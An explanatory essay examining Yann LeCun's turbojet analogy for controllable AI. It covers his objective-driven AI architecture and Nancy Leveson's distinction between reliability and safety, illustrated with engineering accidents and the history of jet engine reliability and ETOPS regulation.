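# Reliability and Safety in the Turbojet Argument for Controllable AI

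## The turbojet argument and the kind of AI it concerns

The turbojet argument is an analogy about the safety of advanced artificial intelligence that Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist, has made in interviews, talks and online posts since 2023. He argues, roughly, that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a jet engine safe, because nobody had built one. Engineers then built one and improved it over decades, and passengers now cross oceans on jets without much thought. In the same way, he argues, AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence will become safe as engineers build and improve it. The main objection draws on system safety, the branch of engineering that studies how accidents happen and how to prevent them. Engineers in that field distinguish reliability from safety, which people often treat as the same thing in everyday speech. Reliability is the probability that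 a machine meets its specification for a given time under given conditions, and safety is the absence of losses that the people concerned consider unacceptable.

The argument gets attention partly because of LeCun's standing. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method of training layered neural networks that underlies today's AI. Hinton and Bengio have since said publicly that they fear what the technology may do. LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta when he began making the argument, thinks this fear is misplaced. His turbojet example has a family connection, since his father was an aeronautical engineer. LeCun also remains fascinated by aircraft, according to Kahn (2023) in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, which mentions his father's work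 too.

### How the argument developed

The early versions of the argument come from the dispute in spring 2023 over an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The letter called for a six-month halt to the training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. LeCun discussed it with Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, in a conversation transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. LeCun asked how anyone could design seat belts for a car that does not exist, or safe jet engines before the invention of the airplane. In a post from the same year, he compared talk about AI safety with talk about airliner safety in 1890.

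Remarks like these are about timing. If they are right, detailed safety work has to wait for a design, but that doesn't mean the work will succeed once the design exists. A sceptic in 1930 could have agreed that it was too early to make turbojets safe and still have expected them to keep causing deaths after they were built.

LeCun supplied the missing forecast in the same conversation, when someone in the audience asked what would justify a pause. He answered that the first cars had poor brakes and no safety belts, and that there were no traffic signals. People added these things gradually, aviation followed the same course, and eventually a regulatory agency checked the products. He recommended doing the same with AI by deploying it on a small scale, watching for real rather than imagined harm, and correcting what goes wrong. He saw "no intrinsic qualitative difference between AI and previous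 technological advances". Traffic signals and the regulatory agency are not parts of a car, so even in this account some of the safety came from outside the machine.

The best-known version dates from 13 June 2023, when Meta held a press event in Paris. Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that LeCun said people worry because they struggle to imagine how a technology that does not yet exist could be safe, and that he gave the turbojet in 1930 as his example. The BBC carried the remarks, and other outlets, including TechSpot, repeated them. LeCun also said that an AI would still run in a data centre that people can shut down, and that developers who find a design unsafe can decline to build it. Kahn, who attended, reported his related claim that humans are not stupid enough to give unlimited power to systems that nobody has thoroughly tested in sandboxes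 and virtual environments. The forecast therefore depends on developers finding the dangerous faults before release and holding back when they do.

In the 2023 TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun directed the argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. By LeCun's account, Yudkowsky believes that if humans get a superintelligent system slightly wrong and switch it on, it will immediately escape their control. LeCun compared this to supposing that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests, put a thousand people aboard and hope for the best. He said that jets were actually developed through decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering. TIME's editors inserted a note in his answer that thousands of passengers had died as a result of this trial and error.

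He has also used the comparison to argue about regulation. According to Gizmodo, he likened regulating AI now to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. This is consistent with what he told Ng's audience, where he accepted regulating products but objected to regulating research.

By 2024 the argument had become a claim about how safety work should be organised. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun argued that no general principle of turbojet safety ever existed and that engine makers needed no separate group to work on it, since a better turbojet is also safer and more reliable. On this view, AI needs no special safety provisions either, and engineers need to make better AI. In posts that May, he moved the imagined date to 1925 and pictured someone insisting on the urgent need to control airliners that carry hundreds of people across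 oceans at near the speed of sound. He added that AI researchers did not yet have even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

*EP20* (2025), a December episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, adds a financial motive for the improvement. In its example, someone builds a first turbojet, runs it for ten minutes, and it blows up. Engineers then make the engine reliable because there is money in one that lasts. This motive is plausible, but it applies first to reliability. An airline loses money whenever an engine stops, so it will pay for engines that keep running. The economics of engines does not settle whether buyers would pay as readily to protect people who are not part of the sale.

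LeCun was by then starting a company after twelve years at Meta. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which builds the type of AI he has in mind, and he remains a professor at New York University. LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss the design at length in *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation in the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, without mentioning jet engines. LeCun still rejects fears of extinction, which he called wrong and "extremely destructive" in May 2026 (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). In the same week, Angelo (2026) reported in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* that LeCun sees nothing in AI that differs in kind from earlier technological revolutions. He had told Ng's audience the same thing three years before, in almost the same words.

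### Objective-driven AI

LeCun's argument applies to a design he calls objective-driven AI, not to every AI system. He set out its architecture in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

The design centres on a world model. As LeCun and Manyika define it, the model takes an idea of the state of the world at time t and an imagined action, and predicts the state at time t + 1. It deliberately leaves out most details. LeCun told Fridman that when a camera pans across a room, no system can predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet, though it may well predict that there will be a wall. So the model works with an abstract description, a list of numbers that keeps whatever helps in planning and drops the rest. LeCun's method for learning such descriptions is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. During training, one neural network,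 the encoder, turns a full image into one description and a damaged copy of the image into another, and a second network learns to predict the first description from the second. The main difficulty is what LeCun calls collapse, in which the encoder ignores its input and always produces the same description, making prediction trivially easy and worthless. Meta released a first model of this type for still images, I-JEPA, in June 2023.

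With a world model in hand, the system can plan. In the 2022 paper the procedure is as follows:

1. The system estimates the present state of the world, s(0), from its sensors.
2. A module called the actor proposes a sequence of actions, a(0), a(1) and so on.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one after another: s(t+1) = Pred(s(t), a(t)).
4. A cost module assigns each predicted state a number, higher for worse states, and adds the numbers up: F = C(s(1)) + C(s(2)) + … + C(s(T)).
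5. The actor changes the sequence so as to lower F, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until it finds no cheaper sequence.
6. The system carries out the first action or the first few, observes the result, and starts again.

The cost C has two parts, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). The designers fix the intrinsic cost, IC, and learning does not change it. The second part, TC, is a trainable critic's estimate of the intrinsic cost beyond the end of the plan.

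In his later lectures LeCun divides the cost differently, into a task objective and guardrail objectives. The task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal that a person has set. A guardrail is a cost or a constraint on the predicted states and actions along the way. Written out, the system looks for the actions that minimise

Task(s(T)) + the sum over all steps of Guard(s(t), a(t)).

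Suppose a delivery cart in a warehouse has two routes. The short one has a task cost of 2 but passes close to a worker, so the guardrail adds 10. The long one has a task cost of 5 and passes nobody. The cart takes the long route because its total is 5, compared with 12 for the short one. If the designers had set the guardrail cost at 1, the short route would have totaled 3, and the cart would have taken it. To prevent a low task cost from outweighing safety, the designers can make the guardrail a hard constraint, so that the search discards the short route whatever its task cost. In both forms, the guardrail acts during planning, before the cart moves, and relies on the world model's predictions.

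A plain large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, does none of this. It takes a text, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats. LeCun objects that it does not search for an answer or test one against an objective before giving it. Developers shape its behaviour mainly by fine-tuning. Human raters score many of its answers, and further training makes answers like the good ones more probable and answers like the bad ones less probable, but does not rule the bad ones out. LeCun told Manyika that developers can fine-tune for the common questions, but that a long tail of other prompts always remains, and on those the model may produce nonsense.

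LeCun therefore concedes much of what his critics say about present systems. Kahn reports his view that language models are not controllable and that users may be able to easily overcome any guardrails placed on them. Of people who call these models unsafe, LeCun said, "They are right. It’s not. But it’s also not the future." He predicted on the same occasion that developers would almost completely abandon language models within a few years. More than three years later they have not, and he told Manyika that many people in AI believe they already have the right paradigm and need only scale it up. The line between language models and the kind of AI he proposes is also less sharp than it was, because some current systems have a language model write many candidate answers and a second network choose the best. LeCun accepts this as a form of search, though a very primitive one.

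Not everyone who takes the architecture seriously accepts that it makes AI controllable. The essay *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the design could produce "controllable and steerable" AI, but only if someone first solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost, which the designers must get right by hand.

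### The argument in four premises

LeCun has never set the argument out formally. Put together from his statements, it has four premises.

1. Jet engines began unsafe and became very reliable through repeated redesign, which demand paid for.
2. That reliability is what made flying safe.
3. Engineers can improve objective-driven AI by the same process.
4. The guardrails of objective-driven AI hold by construction.

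The conclusion is that objective-driven AI will become safe and will stay under human control.

Premise 1 is a claim about history, and LeCun states most of it in nearly every version of the argument. He never states Premise 2, but he needs it because the history he tells is about engines and the reassurance he draws from it is about passengers. He moves from one to the other by wording the argument as if reliability and safety were the same thing. At the Paris event he said that turbojets "were eventually made incredibly reliable and safe", as though this were a single achievement. In a 2023 post he wrote that nobody simply solves "the safety problem for turbojets", and in the next sentence he called the activity "engineering-for-reliability". In the TIME interview he shifts from airliners to engines and from safety to reliability within a few lines. He begins with how long it took for airliners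 to become "super safe", moves on to how engineers made turbojets safe, and ends with the talent it takes to design a turbojet "that's reliable".

Treating reliability as safety does little harm when only the engine is considered. An engine that bursts or stops in flight fails its specification and endangers people at the same time, so engineers who remove the causes of failure also remove dangers. The trouble starts when people extend the conclusion from the engine to the whole flight, or from an AI system to everything people do with it.

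Premise 3 rests on LeCun's conviction that AI resembles earlier technologies in the respects that matter. Because he exempts language models from the argument, their failures are not direct evidence against it, nor are their successes evidence for it. The evidence has to come from systems that plan with world models, and he does not claim that any of these yet approaches human ability. His timetable raises a further difficulty. In 2023 he expected human-level AI within the next few decades. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, describes him as optimistic that it could arrive within five to ten years. By his own account, airliners needed decades of refinement. If his shorter estimate is right, much of the corresponding work on AI would have to take place after the powerful systems exist, unless lessons from weaker ones carry over.

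The main source for premise 4 is again the TIME interview. LeCun said that designers would hard-wire the objectives so that the system, "by construction, cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails". He granted that someone must still design the guardrails, but thought this easier than people suppose because it resembles writing laws for people.

This premise is in tension with premise 3. If guardrails hold by construction, it is not obvious why they should need decades of trial and correction, and if they do need correction, the early ones will sometimes let harm through. The two premises are compatible only if they cover different things. The search can be built so that it always respects whatever guardrails it has, and this might be true of the first working system. But designers would have to learn from experience whether those guardrails rule out the right things.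 LeCun told Fridman that he expects this to happen, with engineers correcting a guardrail after it turns out wrong and the system does something unexpected. On that reading, "by construction" guarantees only that the system obeys its guardrails.

LeCun also argues separately for the conclusion's second half, about control. He says the wish to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies and does not come with intelligence, and he cites the orangutan as an intelligent animal without it. He adds that designers can choose an AI's objectives, so they can leave domination out. He told Manyika that even AI systems that surpass scientists at research would work for them as a staff of assistants, and that "we will still be their boss."

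System-safety researchers, most prominently Nancy Leveson of MIT, reply that a machine can do exactly what its specification requires and still contribute to a disaster. This is because safety depends on the machine together with its users, operators, organisations and surroundings. If they are right, a perfectly reliable objective-driven AI whose guardrails all work as written could still cause unacceptable losses.

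## Reliability and safety as separate properties

Premise 2 of the turbojet argument holds that reliable engines are what made flying safe. To judge it, one needs exact meanings for both words, and Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, defines each without using the other. For reliability, the definition amounts to a formula. If T is the time at which a part first departs from its specified behaviour, its reliability over a period t is

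R(t) = P(T > t, given the stated conditions).

The first departure from specified behavior is a failure. Leveson uses car brakes to show how narrow the word "failure" is. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes may still be perfectly reliable, because they met their specification, which did not include stopping in so short a distance. The definition includes operating conditions because any part will break if run hard enough or long enough.

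In a later paper, *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) prefers the term "specified function" to "intended function" when describing a part. Engineers cannot design for an intention that people decide on only after a crash.

To define safety, the people with a stake in the system have to list the losses they consider unacceptable. The list nearly always includes death and injury, and it can go much further. For a mission to the outer planets, one of the examples in the 2011 book, the losses included carrying microbes from Earth to a moon that might have life and failing to collect the scientific data. If a failed mission counts as a loss, a probe that breaks down and collects nothing is unsafe as well as unreliable. Safety and reliability differ most clearly when the list covers only harm to people and their surroundings.

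Some industries define safety as an acceptable level of risk, and British government standards commonly use the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable". Leveson objects that people who profit from a system and people it may injure will disagree about what is reasonable. She prefers to treat safety as an absolute ideal and ask how close a system comes to it. In her view, a system without losses has behaved safely so far, and predictions about its future concern risk, which is a separate subject.

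Engineers work on hazards rather than directly on losses, because a loss usually depends on things outside their control. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss when it coincides with the worst conditions outside. An uncontrolled release of gas from a chemical plant is a hazard, but whether it kills anyone depends on the wind and on who lives nearby, which the plant's designers don't control. She also excludes states that a system has to be in to do its job. For air traffic control, two aircraft in the air are not a hazard, but two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation are. The definition does not mention failure, so a hazard can arise when no part has failed, and a part can fail without creating a hazard.

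### The four combinations

Reliability concerns whether a system meets its specification and safety concerns whether it causes losses, so a system can have both, either one alone, or neither. Leveson illustrates the difference with the example of a gun. If someone fires it away from themselves in the middle of an empty desert, and it works, the gun is reliable and the act is safe. If they do the same in a crowded mall, the gun is just as reliable but the act is unsafe. Inspecting the gun could not distinguish the two cases, because the difference is who is nearby.

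Whole systems, and not only parts like the gun, can be reliable but unsafe. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that makes its product day after day, as its owners intended, while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood.

An industrial saw with an oversensitive guard would be unreliable but safe. Ten times a day, the guard might brake the blade when no hand is near it. The saw constantly fails its specification and probably loses its owner money, but each failure leaves it in a harmless state. Engineers call a design fail-safe when its failures end this way.

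People can also be unreliable but safe. An operator who ignores the prescribed procedure is, strictly speaking, unreliable, yet Leveson notes that operators have often prevented accidents this way when the procedure did not suit the circumstances. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, by contrast, operators contributed to the accident by following their training instructions. She adds that managers tend to praise deviations from procedure when they turn out well and punish them as unreliability when they do not.

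Early high-pressure steam engines were unreliable and unsafe. They transformed industry and transport in the first half of the nineteenth century, but their boilers exploded often and disastrously. Engineers added safety devices, which did not work because nobody yet understood how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion affected it. LeCun's imagined first turbojet, which blows up after ten minutes, is unreliable and unsafe in the same way. An engineer who has worked only on machines whose main danger is bursting would have little reason to distinguish reliability from safety.

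### Accidents in which no part fails

Leveson divides accidents into two main types. In a component-failure accident, one or more parts fail to meet their specification. Engineers usually treat such failures as random and have well-tested remedies for them, including backup parts, extra strength, and scheduled replacement. In a component-interaction accident, every part meets its specification, but the way the parts interact causes the loss.

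Her main example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during descent. Engineers expected these signals as part of the legs' normal operation. But the programmers had learned from others on the project that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the descent engines too early and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but nobody had accounted for the legs unfolding while the software was checking for a landing.

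A chemical plant in Britain had a similar accident. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a batch reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser, which turned vapour from the reactor back into liquid. *Software System Safety* (Leveson, 2004) gives the rule that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst goes into the reactor, so the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. The computer's requirements did not enforce this rule, and the plant reached a hazardous state with every component, software included, working as specified. More reliable valves would not have prevented this, because they would have followed the same commands.

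The first Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996, reused the inertial reference system from Ariane 4, the unit that works out a rocket's position and motion. The unit had operated safely on Ariane 4. Leveson writes that the unit did not change, but the rocket around it did. Ariane 5 flew a higher trajectory, and the old unit contributed to its explosion. Whether the unit failed depends partly on whether one applies the specification written for Ariane 4 or the one that Ariane 5 needed. Either way, reliability holds only under given conditions, so the unit's good record on Ariane 4 could not show how it would perform on a rocket that flew differently.

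Some of these classifications are open to dispute. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a Milstar military satellite costing about $800 million in a useless orbit because someone had entered a constant in the guidance software as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. Leveson counts the loss as a faulty interaction between two pieces of software, since both worked correctly on the data they received. But the person who typed the number did not do what the job required, and neither did the people who were supposed to check it. If they count as components, components failed. A critic could say the same of the chemical reactor, where somebody wrote inadequate requirements.

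The distinction is still useful because the two types of accident need different remedies. A second valve protects a plant if the first one sticks, but a second computer running the same software would have made the same decision about the catalyst. Leveson argues that spare parts and safety margins do not apply to software and do nothing to prevent interaction accidents, and can even contribute to them by making a design more complicated.

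### When the two goals conflict

Raising reliability can also lower safety in simpler ways. In Leveson's example, a stronger pressure tank is more reliable because it ruptures less often, but when it does rupture, the pressure inside is higher and the damage may be worse. Whether the stronger tank is safer overall depends on how much rarer the ruptures are and how much more harm each one does.

A more common conflict arises when something goes wrong during operation and the system can either switch to a harmless state or continue its task at greater risk. The oversensitive saw always stops, and its owner could make it far more reliable by disconnecting the guard. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, since the most effective protections against accidental detonation also make the weapon less likely to detonate when its owners want it to.

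Leveson explains such conflicts by separating a system's requirements from its constraints. Requirements come from the system's purpose, such as producing chemicals, while constraints limit how it may pursue that purpose, for instance by forbidding it to expose bystanders to toxins. Safety is usually a constraint, though for some systems, such as air traffic control, it is also part of the purpose. Safety constraints can also conflict with one another. An automated train's doors must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency evacuation. If the train has to be evacuated in a smoke-filled tunnel, more reliable door motors would not settle which rule should take priority.

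### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Leveson concludes from cases like these that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The reactor had reliable parts and was unsafe, so reliability is not sufficient, and the saw is safe although it keeps stopping, so reliability is not necessary. She argues against the assumption that accidents will not happen if nothing fails, which she also finds in official documents. The 2004 lecture notes quote an expert panel on the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. Under the heading of safety, the panel recommended improving reliability and then verifying it by "extensive test/fix/test in challenging environments", much as LeCun recommends for AI.

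Many reliability engineers think the claim goes too far, and Latino (2017) collects their replies in *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* Latino, who ran a company that helps firms analyse failures, accepts that a reliable operation can be unsafe. But he holds that it is inherently safer than an unreliable one, because it has fewer stops, restarts and surprises that people must correct in a hurry. The plant consultant Ron Moore, whom he quotes, calls Leveson's conclusion "a really bad assumption, even risky". Moore has six sets of data from different companies in which injury rates fall as overall equipment effectiveness (a plant's good output as a share of what it could achieve) rises. Twelve years of records from the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an American military test centre, show a similar pattern, with fewer injuries when there was less unplanned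 downtime and less overdue maintenance.

The explanation is plausible, because somebody has to reach into a jammed machine, often under pressure to restart it, so fewer jams mean fewer chances to lose a finger. Moore also reports that some manufacturers reduced injuries without becoming more reliable, by requiring workers to wear protective equipment and isolate machines before repair. Their improvement eventually stopped, and he thinks only a more reliable process could take them further. If he is right, manufacturers can make early gains in safety without improving reliability, but not later ones.

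Moore's evidence supports a correlation between reliability and safety, but he cautions that it may not be causal. Well-managed plants may look after both their machines and their workers, and Moore thinks leadership and culture matter more than any particular method of analysis. He also uses "reliability" more broadly than Leveson does, generally to mean the ability of a whole business to deliver its product in a timely, cost-effective and safe manner, which makes safety part of the definition. His equipment measure does not include safety, so the correlation is not circular, but his disagreement with Leveson is smaller than it first appears. After looking through her chapter, he agreed that the two properties are different.

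The data also concern injuries to workers. Leveson regards workplace safety and the safety of engineered systems as almost totally different fields, and a plant could have very few crushed fingers and still be heading for a large explosion. Moore's figures are not evidence about rare accidents of that size.

The two sides fit together if one splits the probability of a loss into two parts:

P(loss) = P(failure) × P(loss given failure) + P(no failure) × P(loss given no failure).

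Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine has a 10% chance of failing in a year, that 20% of failures harm someone, and that a year without failure still has a 1% chance of harm through some unforeseen interaction. The yearly chance of harm is then 2% + 0.9% = 2.9%. Halving the failures reduces it to 1.95%, so reliability and safety rise together, as the reliability engineers say. Eliminating all failures still leaves a 1% chance of harm, which further work on reliability cannot reduce. And if the halving comes from a change like the stronger tank, so that half of the remaining failures now do harm, the chance of harm rises to 3.45%. Nobody can confidently estimate such figures for a complex system, but the equation explains why the correlation between reliability and safety varies among machines, since it depends on how much of the danger comes from failures.

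Leveson accepts that until recently reliability was in many cases a reasonable proxy for safety, because most accidents involved component failures. In her view, software and growing complexity have changed that, since engineers can no longer test or think through every interaction in advance. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, still calls the assumptions about accidents behind the older safety tools "no longer complete". *STPA Handbook*, a manual for her method of hazard analysis, lists both component failures and unsafe interactions as causes of accidents.

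A separate difficulty for Leveson's claim is that some functions have no harmless way to stop. Certain fighter aircraft are unstable by design and need continuous correction by a computer. Leveson says that they would otherwise crash every time someone tried to fly them, so a reliable flight computer is necessary for their safety. The lecture notes also quote a report in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reasons that its automation for air traffic control is safety-critical and must therefore have ultra-high reliability. She presents this as another confusion of the two properties. The inference is wrong in general, because a safety-critical machine may be able to stop harmlessly. It is easier to defend for air traffic control, since aircraft already in flight cannot stop and wait for a system to restart.

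Her claim is consistent with these cases because she denies only that safety always requires high reliability. Whether a given system needs high reliability to be safe depends on its design. If engineers built a stable aircraft that a pilot could fly without the computer, an extremely reliable computer would be less necessary. Even in the unstable aircraft, reliability is not sufficient for safety, because a flight computer that never stops can still steer the aircraft into a mountain if its instructions lead there.

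Writing safety into the specification would make the two properties identical only if the specification ruled out every hazard in advance. If the chemical plant's specification forbids toxic releases, a plant that leaks has failed, so a perfectly reliable plant would never leak. But a specification can also be wrong about a hazard it covers. The Mars lander's programmers had a rule for signals from the landing legs, and it was wrong. Making software more likely to meet a mistaken requirement does not correct the requirement, and Leveson finds that most software-related accidents come from errors in the requirements and from conditions that differ from those the designers assumed.

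## How jet engines became reliable

According to premise 1 of the turbojet argument, engineers made jet engines reliable by redesigning them repeatedly. The record supports LeCun on how much reliability improved and how long that took. It supports him less on who improved it, because regulators, airlines, mechanics and pilots did much of the work alongside the engine makers.

### The first production engines

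The Junkers Jumo 004 was the first jet engine built in large numbers. It powered the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first operational jet fighter. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Junkers Jumo 004 Turbojet*, development began in 1937, the first flight test took place in March 1942, and factories had produced more than 5,000 engines by Germany's surrender in May 1945.

These engines lasted 25 hours on average, according to The Future of Things' *Jet Engine Development in Germany*. Fandom's *Junkers Jumo 004* gives 10 to 25 hours, but its editors have marked the figure as unsourced. Today's airliner engines run roughly a thousand times as long. According to *Jet Engine Problems*, a US government note, they often run for tens of thousands of hours before mechanics remove them for a scheduled inspection.

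The weak part was the turbine, a ring of blades that the hot exhaust spins to drive the compressor at the front of the engine. The blades have to withstand the pull of their own rotation while the heat softens them. Junkers made them from a steel containing nickel, chromium and titanium. The Future of Things explains that the available alloys could not resist the heat well enough, and that even the cooling system the engineers added did not protect the blades for long. Pilots could make the problem worse by opening the throttle too quickly, which added fuel faster than the cooling air could carry the heat away and softened the blades. Fandom's account suggests that a skilled pilot could perhaps double an engine's life.

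Some faults took longer to find. In early tests, supposedly identical blades lasted for very different times. Junkers solved this only by 1944, by closely controlling the forging, according to a technical history posted on the forum WW2inColor. Warbirds Resource Group's *Junkers Jumo 004 Turbojet* records that the production version passed several 100-hour tests in 1943, but that its turbine blades began to fail later that year. The blades' natural vibration frequency lay within the engine's running range, so the engine could shake them until they broke. Engineers raised the frequency by tapering the blades more and shortening them by one millimetre.

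These repairs are the sort of work LeCun describes. They also show that a good test result can guarantee little, since the engines that reached the squadrons lasted about a quarter as long as the ones that had passed the 100-hour tests.

### Shutdown rates

The usual measure of reliability for engines in service is the in-flight shutdown rate, the number of times engines stop in the air divided by the hours they have run. The count includes engines that crews switch off as a precaution. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), a rule on long flights, averages the rate over the latest twelve months. If the rate λ is constant, the reliability over t hours is R(t) = e^(−λt), and the chance of a shutdown on a flight of t hours is very nearly λt.

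Figures for the early decades vary in quality. The trade site AirlineRatings gives 0.9 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for the first jets. *Engine Failure During Takeoff*, on the aviation-safety reference site SKYbrary, gives about 40 per 100,000 flight hours in the 1960s, which it equates to every engine failing once a year. Two studies from a US Navy engine laboratory counted shutdowns across the whole American airline fleet. *Rotor Burst Protection Program* (Mangano and DeLucia, 1974) reported 2,854 in 19.6 million engine hours during 1972, and *Statistics on Aircraft Gas Turbine Engine Rotor Failures* (Delucia, Salvino and Russo, 1987) reported 5,095 in 20.7 million during 1981.

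Shutdown rates for newer engines come mostly from manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting low ones. CFM International's *That's Not Something You See Every Day* claims 0.002 shutdowns per 1,000 hours for the engine of the Boeing 737. Aviation Week's *Pratt&Whitney's PW4000 engine operating on the Boeing 767* reports 0.0026 for that engine. General Electric claimed one shutdown per million hours for its GE90 in a press release quoted on Aviation Stack Exchange. The table converts these rates to a common scale.

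| Period or engine | Shutdowns per 100,000 hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First jets | 90 | AirlineRatings |
| 1960s | 40 (flight hours) | SKYbrary |
| US fleet, 1972, with turboprops | 15 | Mangano and DeLucia |
| US fleet, 1981, with turboprops | 25 | Delucia and colleagues |
| Best rate the FAA thought possible before 1985 | 2 | FAA |
| Rates achieved by 2007 | 1 or lower | FAA |
| PW4000 on the Boeing 767 | 0.26 | Aviation Week |
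| CFM56-7B on the Boeing 737 | 0.2 | CFM International |
| GE90 | 0.1 | Aviation Stack Exchange |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. Shutdown rates can hardly have fallen from 25 to 2 per 100,000 hours within four years, so much of that gap must come from what each source counted. The fleet totals cover every type of engine, including the turbines that drive propellers, while the FAA was describing the best the industry could do. Even so, a fall from tens of shutdowns per 100,000 hours to fewer than one is far too large for differences in counting to explain.

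The data are more consistent for the most dangerous kind of engine failure, the uncontained rotor burst, in which pieces of a spinning part pierce the engine casing and can strike the cabin or fuel tanks. Mangano and DeLucia counted 30 bursts in 1972, or 1.5 per million engine hours. DeLucia and colleagues counted 16 in 1981, or 0.8 per million. By 1989 the rate was about 0.5.

The decline was uneven. The yearly count was unusually high from 1967 to 1973, apart from 1968. Delucia and colleagues think this was probably because newly developed engines were entering service, such as Pratt & Whitney's JT9D, which powered the early Boeing 747s. In 1972, JT9Ds in the US fleet had about 12 rotor failures that threw off fragments for every hundred engines in use. By 1981 the figure was 1.3. Despite decades of experience with jets, engineers had to repeat part of the learning for a new generation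 of engines.

The causes of rotor failure also changed. Design faults, including wrong predictions of how long parts would last, caused 70 failures in 1972 and 16 in 1981, over a similar number of engine hours. Failures caused by objects sucked into the engine fell only from 52 to 35, and Delucia and colleagues wrote that preventing them still seemed beyond the reach of the technology. Investigators could not establish a cause for 44 of the 1981 failures, so the difference between the two declines may be smaller than it looks. Still, redesign seems to have removed engines' own faults faster than it dealt with outside hazards.

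### Tests, reports and inspections

A new engine design has to pass a regulator's tests before airlines can use it. In the blade-off test, engineers release a fan blade while the engine runs at full speed, and the casing has to contain the debris without a fire. In bird-ingestion tests, they fire birds into a running engine. The engine may stop after taking in one very large bird but must not endanger the aircraft, and after several medium-sized birds it must keep most of its thrust. According to AirlineRatings, an engine must also keep running while testers pour in 4.5 tons of water a minute, and then withstand three-quarters of a ton of hail in 30 seconds.

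These tests did not fully predict how engines would behave in service. American certification already required casings to hold broken blades in 1972, but blades escaped in 24 of that year's 121 failures in which blades broke, a number Mangano and DeLucia found surprisingly high. When one of the heavy disks that carry the blades burst, the casing never held it. Safety therefore depends on preventing disks from bursting, so engineers spin sample disks to destruction to learn how long they last, and airlines inspect disks in service for cracks.

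Regulators also require airlines and manufacturers to learn from failures. An airline that flies twin-engine aircraft on long routes must report every unplanned engine shutdown to the FAA within 96 hours. Manufacturers must tell every operator about any changes needed to keep the world fleet's shutdown rate below a set limit. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey. AIA's *CAAM lessons learned* describes how rival engine makers also pool their failure records so that each can apply the others' lessons to new designs.

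At one shutdown per 100,000 engine hours, a twin-engine airliner flying eight-hour routes will have a shutdown about once in 6,200 flights, according to Defense Daily. Manufacturers design airliners to fly with one engine stopped, and crews train for it, so a shutdown typically does not threaten the safety of the flight, according to *Jet Engine Problems*. The crew makes a precautionary landing with fire engines waiting near the runway.

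### Long flights on two engines

The regulation of twin-engine flights over oceans is the clearest link between engine reliability and a safety rule. For decades the FAA required two-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport at single-engine speed. It allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes under a new scheme in 1985, and 180 minutes in 1988. The scheme became known as ETOPS, which now stands for extended operations. The 2007 rule made it permanent and made still longer diversions possible.

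Permission depends on the shutdown rate of the whole world fleet of a given aircraft with a given engine. The limits are in the text of the regulation, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*:

- up to 120 minutes from an airport, 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours (5 per 100,000);
- up to 180 minutes, 0.02 (2 per 100,000);
- beyond 180 minutes, 0.01 (1 per 100,000).

FAA regulations contained the same wording in September 2026. The FAA can approve exceptions. An aircraft that misses the stricter limit for 180 minutes can also qualify for 120 minutes if its manufacturer lists changes that would lower the rate.

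On the usual route to approval, the fleet must first accumulate 250,000 engine hours. The manufacturer then lists every shutdown with its circumstances and cause, and generally has to supply a fix that works. The fleet needs this much experience because low rates are hard to measure. At 1 shutdown per 100,000 hours, it would have only two or three in 250,000 hours. The FAA gives the example of an airline whose ten twin-engine aircraft each fly ten hours a day, for a total of 73,000 engine hours a year. A single shutdown in a year gives that airline a rate of 1.4 per 100,000 hours, which is above the strictest limit, even if its engines are good. The FAA therefore doesn't withdraw an airline's permission because of a high rate alone.

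With the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a way to get approval before an aircraft had any service record. The manufacturer must show that the new design avoids the relevant faults of its earlier designs and fly long test flights that include diversions on one engine. This substitutes experience with earlier aircraft for experience with the new one, which is reasonable only to the extent that they are similar.

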